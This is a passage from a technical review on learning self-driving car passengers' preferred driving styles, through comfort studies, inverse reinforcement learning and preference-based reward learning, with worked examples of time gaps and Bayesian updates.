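The situation can also change how much a passenger minds a manoeuvre. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues describe an experiment by Carlowitz and colleagues in which passengers were more comfortable with gentle braking at crossings, but accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. A rule that always penalised hard braking by the same amount would not capture this difference.

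Passengers' understanding of what the car is doing also matters at red lights. In Beggiato and colleagues' city ride, approaching a red light caused more discomfort than joining a fast road or having another vehicle cut in, and only roadworks on the city highway caused more. The researchers suggest that passengers were unsure whether the car had detected the light. If so, an on-screen message might help more than earlier braking, and training a model only on the car's motion would lead to the wrong conclusion.

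Danger does not always make passengers want a gentler style. Delmas and colleagues report that participants in Griesche and colleagues' overtaking study preferred their own style more strongly when another vehicle was approaching at 160 km/h in the left-hand lane than when the lane was empty. In the 2017 experiment, the difference between participants' preferred style and their own also varied by task.

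Comparisons between stretches of road are hard to interpret because the rides themselves differ from place to place. On the tightest village bends in Peng and colleagues' study, the odds of a higher comfort rating were about 19 times as great for the defensive ride as for the aggressive one. On the tightest country bends, they were 2.6 times as great. Passengers may care more about caution in a village, or the aggressive driver may have taken the village bends badly, in which case passengers' preferences may have been the same in both places. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to vary speed and braking by the same amounts on each stretch.

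People may also respond differently to the same change in conditions. Delmas and colleagues cite one of their earlier studies, in which bad driving conditions reduced comfort less among people who trusted automated cars most. If so, a car would need to adjust its driving in rain more for some passengers than for others.

### Whether the preference lasts

Beggiato and colleagues invited their 28 participants back after a year. The city ride was identical both times. In the other ride, the car approached a slower truck three times, and it came within 2.7 metres of the truck in the second year, compared with 9.2 metres in the first. People who had reported more discomfort than others in the first year mostly did so again, even though the approach to the truck had become more alarming. The rank correlation between discomfort in the two years was .71 for the city ride and .82 for the truck ride.

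Part of this stability may come from how people use a lever. Seven participants never pressed it during the first city ride, and four of them did not press it during the second either. Those four may have been comfortable both times, or they may seldom complain. In the first year, discomfort on the truck ride and discomfort on the city ride had a correlation of .78, about as high as the correlation for the same city ride in two different years. The study therefore shows a lasting difference in how readily people report discomfort, but provides less evidence about whether each person still objected to the same manoeuvres.

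A rank correlation can be high even if everyone became much more comfortable, as long as they kept the same order. The average discomfort on the city ride hardly changed, but two short rides a year apart give people little chance to adapt. Beggiato and colleagues acknowledge that regular trips in one's own automated car could have a different effect.

In Vasile and colleagues' study, average trust rose slightly after a single automated drive, from 3.47 to 3.64 out of five, whether or not the car's style resembled the participant's own. If gaining trust changed a person's preferred speed as much as Delmas and colleagues' formula suggests, and if the two trust scales were comparable, this rise of 0.17 would raise that speed by about a third of a km/h. It would take many such rides to change the preferred speed much, and trust probably does not keep rising at the same rate.

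Regular passengers of self-driving taxis could provide better evidence, but the comparison would have to follow the same people over time, because passengers who dislike the ride tend to stop using the service. Those who remain would look more comfortable on average each month even if nobody's preference had changed.

### What a model has to allow for

Since the best time gap is the square root of the ratio of the weight on closeness to the weight on delay, at least one of these weights must depend on both the passenger and the situation. A simple way to do this is to multiply the weight on closeness by one factor for the person and another for the conditions.

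Suppose the weight on delay is always 1. In dry weather the commuter's weight on closeness is 4, so she wants a gap of two seconds, and her colleague's is 1, so he wants a gap of one second. If heavy rain multiplies the weight on closeness by 2.25, hers becomes 9 and his 2.25, and their preferred gaps grow to 3 seconds and 1.5 seconds. The car can predict the gap she wants in rain before she has ridden in rain, by combining her dry-weather weight with the effect of rain learned from other passengers.

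This also reduces how much the car has to learn. The roads, weather and traffic that Delmas and colleagues studied make 12 combinations, so learning a separate weight for each of 100 passengers in every combination would require 1,200 estimates. Using one factor for each person and one for each combination would require 112. This reduction depends on everyone responding to rain in the same proportion, which is doubtful if trust makes a difference. The model could let each person's response differ, but the car would then need rides in the rain to learn those responses.

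A new passenger has given the car no evidence at all, and her first few choices may be untypical. Statisticians deal with this through partial pooling, in which the estimate for each person starts at the group average and moves towards her own results as they accumulate:

estimate = group average + *n* / (*n* + *k*) × (her average − group average)

Here *n* counts the rides after which she told the car what gap she wanted, and *k* is the variance of one person's answers from ride to ride divided by the variance of preferences between people. The larger *k* is, the more slowly the car moves its estimate away from the group average. It therefore adjusts slowly if a person's answers vary a lot from ride to ride, and sooner if people differ greatly from one another.

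Suppose passengers in dry weather want 1.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds between people, and one person's answers vary from ride to ride with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. Then *k* is 0.64 ÷ 0.16, or 4. The commuter really wants two seconds, but she is nervous on the morning of her first ride and asks for 2.6 afterwards.

| Rides | Her average answer | Weight on her answers | Car's estimate |
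|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | 0% | 1.60 s |
| 1 | 2.60 s | 20% | 1.80 s |
| 4 | 2.20 s | 50% | 1.90 s |
| 16 | 2.00 s | 80% | 1.92 s |
| 36 | 2.00 s | 90% | 1.96 s |

The car would have been wrong by 0.6 seconds if it had used only her first answer, and would have stayed wrong by 0.4 seconds if it had used the group average. With partial pooling, it is wrong by 0.2 seconds after one ride and by less as she takes more. By the sixteenth ride, her own average is more accurate than partial pooling, but only by 0.08 seconds.

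The car could start with the average preference of people who drive as fast as the passenger or trust automation as much as she does. But trust explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in Delmas and colleagues' survey, so the car would still have to learn from her rides most of what sets her apart.

Partial pooling works less well if passengers fall into distinct groups. If half of them wanted a gap of one second and half wanted 2.2, the average would again be 1.6, and hardly anyone would like it. In Peng and colleagues' study, ratings of how natural the aggressive ride felt similarly formed two clusters. When there are distinct groups, the model should first estimate which one a new passenger probably belongs to. With the same variation from ride to ride, a first answer of 2.6 seconds would make the commuter about six times as likely to be in the cautious 2.2-second group as in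 the other.

The formula also gives a ride from last year the same weight as one from yesterday, which is a mistake if the commuter's preference is changing. One remedy is to cut the weight of every past ride by 5 per cent each time she takes a new one. Her whole history then never counts for more than 20 new rides, and if she comes to want a shorter gap, her newer answers gradually outweigh the old ones. A faster reduction would let the car adapt sooner, but a few nervous mornings would also have more effect on how it drove.

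## What a reward learned from the user's own driving gets wrong

The partial-pooling formula works only if passengers tell the car, after a ride, what gap they wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning does not need their answers, because it estimates a person's weights from recordings of her driving. With enough recordings, it can estimate them very accurately. But the weights she drives by may be wrong for her as a passenger, and more recordings will not correct that.

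### How driving becomes a set of weights

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes two problems with inferring a driver's weights by looking for ones that make everything the driver did the best available choice. First, people drive imperfectly, so there are often no weights under which their choices clearly beat every alternative. Second, if every weight is zero, all options score the same, so any behaviour counts as best.

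Their solution gives every possible trajectory (the path a car takes, including its timing) a probability that rises with the exponential of its reward:

P(trajectory) = exp(reward) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Under this formula, a driver can choose badly, but very bad choices should be rare.

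The weights then come from a repeated comparison:

1. Describe each recorded trajectory by its features, such as closeness and delay, and average them over all the recordings.
2. Pick some starting weights and calculate the average features that the formula predicts.
3. If the driver came closer to other cars than predicted, lower the weight on closeness. If he kept further away, raise it. Do the same for the other features.
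4. Repeat until the predicted averages match the recorded ones.

Many driving patterns share the same averages. Someone who always keeps a medium gap can have the same average closeness as someone who alternates between short and long gaps. The exponential formula gives the matching pattern with the highest entropy, so it favours no trajectory more than the averages require.

Ziebart and colleagues used the method to predict routes, not driving style. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. From these data they learned a single set of weights, shared by all the drivers, for 22 features such as road types and turns. On trips outside the training data, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Kuderer and colleagues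 (2015) later applied inverse reinforcement learning to driving style. According to *MAVERIC*, they personalised an automated car's behaviour through a learned cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

Moving from route recommendations to self-driving cars was a bigger change than it may appear. Ziebart and colleagues suggested that a navigation system could personalise its route recommendations by passively observing one user. A person who follows a recommended route is still driving, so weights learned from her driving suit that use. In a self-driving car she is a passenger, but the weights still describe her as a driver.

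### Three gaps at 25 metres per second

Suppose a man follows other cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and keeps a time gap of 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. Each gap has a closeness cost and a delay cost, invented for this example in place of the earlier formulas for closeness and delay. The weight on delay is fixed at one, so there is only one weight, *w*, to learn:

reward = −(*w* × closeness) − delay

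The probability that he keeps a particular gap is proportional to exp(5 × reward). The 5 is the sharpness of his choices. If it were zero, he would choose at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably he picks the gap with the highest reward. His *w* is 0.4 when he drives and 1.0 when he is a passenger.

| Time gap | Distance | Closeness cost | Delay cost | Reward as driver | How often he drives at it | Reward as passenger |
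|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 25 m | 1.0 | 0 | −0.40 | 59% | −1.00 |
| 1.5 s | 37.5 m | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.50 | 36% | −0.80 |
| 2.0 s | 50 m | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.88 | 5% | −1.00 |

An engineer has 100 recordings of the user's driving, 59 at one second, 36 at a second and a half and five at two seconds. Their average closeness cost is 0.78. She first tries a *w* of 1.0, but the formula predicts an average of 0.54, so the weight is too high. With a *w* of zero it predicts 0.90, so the weight is too low. At 0.4 it predicts 0.78, which matches the recordings, so she stops.

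She has correctly found his weight as a driver, a *w* of 0.4. A car that uses it will follow the car ahead at a gap of one second, which has the highest reward for that weight. As a passenger, however, he likes a gap of a second and a half best, and dislikes a one-second gap as much as a two-second one.

The difference between driver and passenger does harm only when it is large enough to change what the car does. The car would have kept a gap of a second and a half for any *w* between 0.6 and about 1.67, so an estimate of 0.7 would have given him the ride he wanted despite being well short of 1.0.

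### Why more recordings do not help

Estimates from different samples of the same man's driving will scatter around some value. This scatter, called variance, shrinks as the samples grow. Bias is the value the estimates scatter around minus the value the engineer needs. Here the estimates centre on 0.4 and the passenger's weight is 1.0, so the bias is −0.6 however long he drives.

| Recordings | Range of 95% of estimates | Chance that the car follows at 1.5 s |
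|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.11 to 0.69 | About 8% |
| 100 | 0.26 to 0.54 | Under 1% |
| 2,500 | 0.37 to 0.43 | Practically none |

The figures are approximate, especially for 25 recordings. With little data, the engineer may overestimate the weight the user applies when driving by enough to give him the ride he wants as a passenger. More data remove this error, so the car becomes less likely to suit him as she measures his driving more accurately.

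The method also guarantees less than it may seem to. Ziebart and colleagues point out that once the average features match, the learned behaviour performs as well as the demonstrated behaviour, whatever the driver's true weights are. This also holds for the weights the man has as a passenger. By those weights, his own mixture of gaps has an average reward of −0.93, and a car that reproduced the mixture would score the same. A car that always kept a gap of a second and a half would score −0.80, so as a passenger he would prefer it to a car that drives as he does.

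More detailed models of the driver have the same limitation, because they still learn what he does at the wheel. In *Driving Style Encoder* (2019), a neural network predicts a new reward function as the situation around the car changes, so engineers don't have to tune one fixed set of weights by hand. If the network were trained on the man's driving, it could learn that he keeps a longer gap in one situation than in another, which a single *w* would miss.

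Basu and colleagues doubt that people can always demonstrate the ride they want rather than their usual driving. In Vasile and colleagues' study, many participants accepted a much gentler ride than the one they had demonstrated.

### Imperfect driving and ambiguous rewards

A learned weight can also be wrong because the person did not drive as she meant to. Haselberger and colleagues note that outside factors keep people from ideal driving, and that drivers staying in their lane keep within a zone they consider safe rather than planning an exact path. Maximum-entropy learning tolerates mistakes, but it assumes that drivers make worse mistakes less often. If a driver keeps making the same mistake, the method treats it as something she wants.

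Suppose a woman has a *w* of 1.0 both as a driver and as a passenger, but in 30 per cent of her recordings her attention wanders and the gap shrinks to one second. The estimate of her weight will settle at about 0.65. More recordings would not reduce this bias either, so an engineer who saw only the weights could mistake it for a difference between driver and passenger. The engineer can correct it by leaving out the stretches in which she was not paying attention. The estimate then returns to 1.0, which is also right for her as a passenger. Doing the same for the man changes nothing, because he usually means to follow at one second.

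A driver who steers unsteadily would also get a car that cuts corners more, even if she never meant to cut them. Suppose the reward for a position in the lane is −*w* × *x*², where *x* is the distance from the middle in metres, and the probability that the driver is at that position is proportional to the exponential of the reward. If her position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, *w* is 12.5, but if it is 0.4 metres, *w* falls to 3.1, a quarter as much. On a straight road this makes no difference, because a car that picks the highest reward will drive in the middle either way. In a bend, a car with the lower weight will move further from the middle to meet other goals, such as saving time.

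Even faithful recordings can fit several reward functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling both of the man's weights and halving the sharpness leaves every probability the same, and the car would still choose the same gap. The ambiguity matters more when two features rise and fall together. He may follow closely only because he dislikes delay, or partly because other drivers cut in when he leaves room. Suppose the cost of cut-ins at the three gaps is 0, 0.15 and 0.4, half the delay cost at each gap. A weight of one on delay and none on cut-ins then fits his driving just as well as a weight of a half on delay and one on cut-ins.

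On a road where nobody cuts in, the two reward functions lead to different gaps. The one based only on delay keeps the car at a one-second gap. With the other, the rewards become −0.40, −0.35 and −0.48, so the best gap is a second and a half. A few recordings from a quiet road could therefore distinguish the two functions, which no number of recordings from the same busy motorway could do.

Recordings from a quiet road would not show how he feels as a passenger. One could write a single reward function for both roles by adding a term that raises the weight on closeness by some amount whenever he is not in control:

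*w* = 0.4 + (*a* × passenger)

Here "passenger" is one when the car drives and zero when he does. The true value of *a* is 0.6. But "passenger" is zero in every recording of his driving, so *a* could be 0.6, zero or negative without changing the probability of anything he did. Recording him on other roads, in other weather or for another ten years cannot reveal the value of *a*. Basu draws a similar practical conclusion in her thesis and proposes ways to learn driving preferences without demonstrations.

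### Copying the user and then softening the copy

If passengers mostly want a car to drive more gently than they do, an engineer could copy the user's driving and make it a little more cautious. This is reasonable because people's own driving helps predict what they want. *MAVERIC*, a system by Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, shows how to make the copy more cautious and why it is difficult to choose how much caution to add.

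The researchers first had 30 people each drive for ten minutes in a motion simulator, on a two-lane carriageway in light traffic. A neural network learned to summarise each person's style in three numbers and to predict the person's speed, following distance and lane changes from those numbers. Conventional controllers then did the driving, so the researchers could impose limits such as a safe distance. The network also had to predict each person's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, scored from 11 to 55. This gave the three-number space a direction along which styles become more aggressive, and the system could move a person's style along it.

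Another 24 people drove and then rode in four versions of the car. One copied their driving, one was equivalent to an aggressiveness score 15 points higher, one to a score 15 points lower, and one kept their aggressiveness but changed other aspects of their style. The copy matched participants' speed with 93.6 per cent accuracy, their time gap when changing lanes with 80.2 per cent and their number of lane changes with 81.0 per cent. Participants rated the lower-scoring car as less aggressive than the copy and the higher-scoring car as more aggressive.

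The system therefore worked technically. But more than 25 per cent of participants preferred the cautious car and more than 20 per cent the aggressive one, so making everyone's driving style more cautious would have been the wrong change for about one person in five. Schrum and colleagues leave open how far the system should shift each person's style.

Personality may influence which driving style people prefer. Participants who scored highly on conscientiousness tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the copy (conscientiousness correlated at −.71 with the copy's advantage in rated competence). Those who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive car more highly compared with the copy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to soften the driving style most for aggressive drivers. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and with several traits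 and ratings to compare among 24 people, some of the correlations could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that people trusted cars they found similar to themselves is weaker still. The published correlation is .16, with a p-value of .001. The 96 ratings came from only 24 people, but even if all the ratings were independent, the p-value would be about .12.

A shift along the aggressive direction also did not change everything a passenger might care about. It changed speed and lane changes, but had no significant effect on the minimum distance to the car ahead. The researchers suggest this is because drivers in light traffic could overtake whenever they liked and did not have to follow anyone. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. If the result is right, though, the commuter in the opening example could ask for a more cautious car and get one that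 drove more slowly but came just as close to the car ahead.

The three-gap example shows how adding the same amount to everyone's *w* can fail. Adding 0.6 is right for the man whose *w* is 0.4 as a driver and 1.0 as a passenger. For someone whose *w* is 0.4 in both roles, it produces a gap half a second longer than he wants. An older driver might have a *w* of 1.8 at the wheel, because she needs time to react, but 1.0 as a passenger. She keeps a two-second gap when she drives and would like a second and a half as a passenger, but the shift raises her *w* to 2.4, so the car still keeps a two-second gap.

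Delmas and colleagues' survey suggests that shifting everyone's speed by the same amount would achieve little. On a clear motorway, a car that copied each respondent's speed would typically miss the speed they wanted by 10.6 km/h (the root mean square of the differences). The best single correction, subtracting the average difference of 2.6 km/h from everyone's speed, would reduce this only to 10.3 km/h, because almost all of the error comes from variation in that difference from person to person.

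A softened copy may still be a good starting point for a new user. To improve on it, the engineer needs evidence from rides to estimate the missing *a* in the formula, which is how much to soften that user's driving.

### Imitating many drivers

Many newer systems use end-to-end driving and do not copy their user. A neural network learns to turn camera images directly into a planned path, usually by imitating large collections of recorded drives. Dong and colleagues say that most of these systems in effect learn one average driving style.

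Imitating many drivers can cancel out some individual quirks. If one driver brakes too late and another too early, the network may learn something in between. But averaging cannot cancel an error that most drivers share. If people generally leave less room when driving than they want as passengers, the average will also leave too little room.

A network that has learned average driving drives more gently than people who drive harder than average and more aggressively than cautious people, so who benefits from it depends on how they drive. Suppose it behaves like a driver with a *w* of 0.7, and so follows at a second and a half. This suits the man with a *w* of 0.4 at the wheel and 1.0 as a passenger better than a copy of his own driving would. But a woman who follows at two seconds and wants the same as a passenger gets less room than a copy would have given her.

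Averaging can also produce driving that nobody demonstrated. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path would go straight into it. Current systems often avoid this by generating several candidate paths and choosing one, which requires a way to score them. Recorded driving is of limited use for this because, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out, each recorded scene contains one path and no scores for the others. A recording of someone following another car at a one-second gap does not show whether a gap of one and a half seconds would have been almost as good or much worse. The paper's system, which chooses among 64 candidates, therefore learns from simulated alternatives that an automatic evaluator scores on six components. These scores do not measure how passengers felt about the ride.

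Human judgements confirm that closeness to the recorded path is a poor measure of quality. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving company Waymo, collected 4,021 short recordings of rare and difficult situations. For a critical moment in a scene, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a path that was unsafe, illegal or too slow to react, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The researchers then scored 19 submitted models on how close their planned paths were to the recorded one and on how well they matched the paths that raters liked. The two measures agreed only mildly. One model was among the closest to the recordings but had a much lower rater score than most, while another was further away than many and scored near the top.

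Two of the models were trained further by trial and error. Poutine, which was rewarded for high rater scores, scored 7.99, and AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. The difference fits the idea that imitation is the wrong target, but the two models also learned from different data, and a model trained on the raters' scoring should do well on it. The raters also judged from camera images and maps, mostly for safety and competence. Someone who wants a two-second gap instead of a one-second gap has a different complaint, since both may be competent driving.

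Experience with deployed cars also suggests that imitation is not enough. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) notes that matching a trajectory recorded just before a human took over may not be desirable driving. Its training method penalizes such trajectories. But it still imitates what the person did after taking over, so the car can still learn a driver's habits from the correction.

Another response to the average style is to adapt the network to each user, which again assumes that people want a car to drive as they do. Dong and colleagues adjusted only the final, path-predicting part of a network to match each of their 50 drivers. On their similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the average rose from 0.665 to 0.680. Repeated drives by the same person scored 0.941 with one another, and drives by different people scored 0.681. If these figures are comparable, the adapted car resembled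 its user about as much as another driver would.

Even so, between 72 and 76 per cent of 50 participants, depending on the route, preferred the adapted car to the original. They may have preferred it because it drove better, rather than because it drove like them, since its score for general driving performance also rose from 58.2 to 70.1. The comparison included no ride gentler than the participant's own, so it could not show whether the car copied them too closely. The researchers also compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning and with learning from preferences, but judged every method by how similar its driving was to the target driver's. That measure penalises any method that learns where a passenger's wishes differ from her own driving.

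*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the gap between average driving and what people prefer by using human feedback to adjust a model that generates paths. It reports that this made the driving more aggressive while keeping the paths within safe and feasible limits. Feedback can therefore move a car away from average driving, but the result may not suit passengers if the people giving the feedback weren't judging as passengers.

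The weights can stay adjustable after the network is trained. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), a planner predicts six separate scores for every candidate path and chooses the path with the best weighted total. Changing the weights can make it favour faster progress, for example. If such a planner had a suitable score for closeness, an engineer could replace the man's 0.4 with 1.0 and keep everything the network had learned about driving from other people, but she would have to get the 1.0 from his reactions to being driven.

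## Learning the reward from passengers' comparisons

To find the man's reward weight as a passenger, an engineer can let him ride at two time gaps and ask which ride he liked better. He does not have to demonstrate anything, put a number on his comfort or know what gap he keeps when he drives. But she learns little from one answer, so she needs a model of how his answers depend on his weight, and she must choose carefully which rides to compare.

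### From a choice to a weight

The usual model is the exponential formula from maximum-entropy learning, applied to two options instead of every possible trajectory. With the sharpness of 5 from the three-gap example, it becomes

P(he prefers ride A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−5 × (reward of A − reward of B)))

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward. He chooses A half the time if the two rides have the same reward, 73 per cent of the time if A's reward is 0.2 higher, and 97 per cent of the time if it is 0.7 higher.

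Suppose the engineer thinks that a passenger's *w*, the weight on closeness, is equally likely to be 0.4, 1.0 or 2.0. The passenger rides at 1.0 and 1.5 seconds and prefers 1.5. If his *w* is 1.0, the rewards are −1.00 and −0.80, so the chance of this answer is 0.731. The engineer multiplies that by the starting probability of 0.333 and gets 0.244. The same calculation gives 0.126 for a *w* of 0.4 and 0.324 for a *w* of 2.0. The three products add up to 0.693, and she divides each by this total so that the new probabilities sum to one. The new probability that *w* is 1.0 is 0.244 ÷ 0.693, or 0.35.

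He then compares 1.5 seconds with 2.0, prefers 1.5 again, and she repeats the calculation from the new probabilities.

| *w* | Best gap | Starting probability | Chance of preferring 1.5 s to 1.0 s | After the first answer | Chance of preferring 1.5 s to 2.0 s | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 s | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 s | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
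| 2.0 | 2.0 s | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

After the first answer, the most probable weight is 2.0, which is wrong, because someone who wanted a two-second gap would be even more likely than this man to reject a one-second gap. The second answer makes 2.0 less probable and the true value the most probable, at 0.43, but that still leaves a 0.57 probability that he would like some other gap best. Even if he chose 1.5 seconds every time, she would have to ask each question seven times, 14 answers in all, before the probability of the true value passed 0.9.

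The car would choose a gap of 1.5 seconds both before the first question and after the second, because that gap is a compromise between the three candidates and has the highest average reward at both points. The car would therefore have suited this man from the start. More questions are worth asking mainly because another passenger's *w* might be 0.4 or 2.0.

### Choosing the next question

Fourteen pairs of rides are a lot for one person to compare, but some pairs are much more informative than others. Engineers can calculate a pair's information gain in advance, which is the average amount by which an answer will reduce their uncertainty about the weight. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At the start of the example, comparing 1.0 with 1.5 seconds gains 0.23 bits and comparing 1.5 with 2.0 gains 0.14. Comparing 1.0 with 2.0 gains 0.48, more than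 the other two together.

A man with a *w* of 0.4 would choose one second over two 92 per cent of the time, and a man with a *w* of 2.0 would choose two seconds 98 per cent of the time. The man in the example likes them equally, so his answer is a coin toss. If the engineer asks twice and he picks each gap once, the probability that his *w* is 1.0 rises to 0.73, because neither of the other weights makes such a contradiction likely. (This assumes that he judges each pair afresh and does not simply remember his last answer.)

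Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied active question choice to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their algorithm builds both trajectories from scratch, within the car's physical limits and with other road users present. It chooses the pair expected to remove the most "volume" (probability before rescaling) from the set of plausible weights. In simulated driving, it approached the correct weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not build their own trajectories.

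Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) also tested the method on people. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, they report that the reward functions learned for the participants were similar, and suggest that telling individuals apart may take more expressive features. This is a risk when personalising a car, because people with different tastes can look alike if the reward function leaves out the features they disagree about.

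*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) also describes a flaw in volume removal. The method favours questions whose possible answers are equally likely, and the surest way to make them equally likely is to show the same ride twice. In the three-gap example, comparing 1.0 with 2.0 seconds scores 0.499 on this measure, while comparing 1.5 seconds with itself scores the maximum, 0.500, even though its information gain is zero.

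A car might have to learn how fast its passenger likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. To split the range in half, it could ask her to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, but she could not tell them apart. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this problem, because information gain is the engineer's uncertainty about her answer minus her own uncertainty about it.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two measures with 15 people, who each answered 30 questions about simulated driving, half chosen by each measure. The participants found the information-gain questions easier and could more often tell the options apart. They also preferred the driving learned from them. However, the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. A passenger who reacts to a ride without doing this first may be less consistent.

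The researchers also tried adding an "About Equal" option, which reduced wrong answers in simulations. With Bıyık and colleagues' threshold for a noticeable difference, if the man answered "About Equal" just once when comparing one second with two, the engineer's probability that his *w* is 1.0 would rise from 0.33 to 0.69.

Choosing the best question also takes time. In a robot-arm study reported in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) proposes generating several questions at once. This shortens the wait, but the later questions in a batch cannot be based on the answers to the earlier ones. Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. They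 assign a number to the burden of each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and end the session when no remaining question is worth its burden.

### Asking for the reason

Suppose the commuter prefers a ride in which the car left more room and braked more softly. Her choice does not show which of the two she liked. The engineer could find out which with more rides, or simply ask her.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tested also asking people which feature mattered most in each choice. Their reward function had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the middle of the lane. They assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward, which is its weight multiplied by how much the two rides differ on it. Someone who cares a great deal about distance to other cars may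 therefore name speed if that distance is almost the same in both rides.

The researchers prepared about 7,000 questions from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. Ten students with at least a year's driving experience answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 comparisons with the extra question. In ten new situations, the students then chose between the driving learned from each set. They chose the driving learned with the extra question 74 per cent of the time, and rated it higher as a ride they would like to take.

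This is encouraging, though the advantage may be smaller than it looks. Twenty two-part questions require 40 answers, so the methods did not take equal effort. The significance tests also have 175 degrees of freedom for ten people, so they appear to treat one person's repeated ratings as largely independent, as the 2017 experiment did.

In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated the sharpness of people's choices at 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 when the feature question followed. If one ride's reward is 0.5 higher, people would choose it 69 per cent of the time in the first case and 94 per cent in the second. Thinking about reasons may have made people more careful. But the algorithm also selected different rides for the two-part questions, with fewer features changing at once, which the researchers suggest made them easier to compare. Asking people to compare the same pairs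 without the feature question would show how much of the difference came from thinking about reasons.

The method can also count the same evidence twice. When the man prefers 1.5 seconds to 1.0, closeness is the only possible reason, since the shorter gap is better for delay. The engineer therefore learns nothing new when the man names it. But the formula treats the choice and the reason as independent observations, so the probability that *w* is 2.0 rises from 0.47 to 0.58. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is a design choice, and mention an alternative in which the reason has to fit the choice. In a ride with many features, several explanations are possible, so the problem is smaller and the reason is more useful.

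### Starting from the user's driving

Recordings of the man's driving give a poor final answer, but they might still be a better starting point than treating all weights as equally likely. DemPref, a method developed by Palan and colleagues, estimates a probability for each set of weights from demonstrations, then updates these probabilities with comparisons. In simulated driving, one demonstration and ten questions gave as accurate a result as 30 questions alone. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order, because the demonstrations help in choosing the questions.

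Both results assume that the demonstrations and the answers come from the same weights. In the simulation, the researchers generated the demonstrations by optimising the same reward function that the algorithm had to find. The proof similarly allows for noisy demonstrations but not systematically wrong ones. Neither result applies to a person who drives with a *w* of 0.4 and wants to be driven with a *w* of 1.0.

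If the engineer starts from the passenger's 100 recordings and takes them at face value, she will consider a *w* of 0.4 more than a thousand trillion times as likely as a *w* of 1.0. On average, he would have to compare one second with two about 60 times before she considered both weights equally likely. Comparisons can correct a biased start, but he might give up and drive himself before they do.

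DemPref addresses this by giving demonstrations less influence. Bıyık and colleagues usually set the sharpness for demonstrations at 0.02, a fiftieth of the value for answers. If the engineer discounts the man's recordings in the same proportion, the starting probabilities become 0.76 for a *w* of 0.4, 0.22 for 1.0 and 0.02 for 2.0. On average, about two answers then make 0.4 and 1.0 equally likely. But she also loses most of the information she could have gotten from the recordings about someone who wants to be driven exactly as he drives.

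She would do better to treat the difference between driving and riding as unknown and learn its usual size from other passengers. If people's *w* is typically 0.3 higher as passengers than as drivers, but the difference varies widely, she can centre the starting estimate for the man on 0.7 and leave plenty of probability for 0.4 and 1.0. She must never give a plausible weight a probability of zero, because each update multiplies that probability by the chance of the man's answer, so it would stay at zero whatever he answered.

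Palan and colleagues found that starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one, though still better than starting from none, in a simulated robot-arm task where good demonstrations were hard to produce. A biased start can also make the questions less useful, because the algorithm chooses them according to its current estimate. An engineer who is almost sure that the man wants a short gap may have him compare 0.8 seconds with 1.0, neither of which he would choose for himself.

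Palan and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the demonstration among the options. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked of the three carries over to the next round. For a car, this would mean starting with a replay of the user's own driving and replacing it only when she prefers something else. After a poor demonstration in simulated driving, it took far more than 25 ordinary questions to match the result of ten of these. But that demonstration was the least useful of 100 for the same true weights, so it is uncertain how much the method would help someone whose preferences change in the passenger seat.

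Fifteen people also tested DemPref, on a real robot arm rather than in a car. Each trained the arm once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions, and they significantly preferred the second system. Many had struggled to control the arm. Most car users can drive well, so for them the advantage of comparisons has to come from the difference between driving and being driven, which this experiment did not involve.

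### Rides and features that the comparisons leave out

The 2017 experiment could identify only the best of four rides, but a reward function can identify a ride that the passenger has never tried. Because the man's answers were divided between gaps of one and two seconds, the engineer chooses 1.5 seconds, which the man has not experienced. This works only if the formula correctly describes his preferences for gaps between one and two seconds. If drivers on his motorway often cut in at 1.5 seconds and he hates it, the prediction will fail, and comparing only the one-second and two-second gaps would never reveal the mistake.

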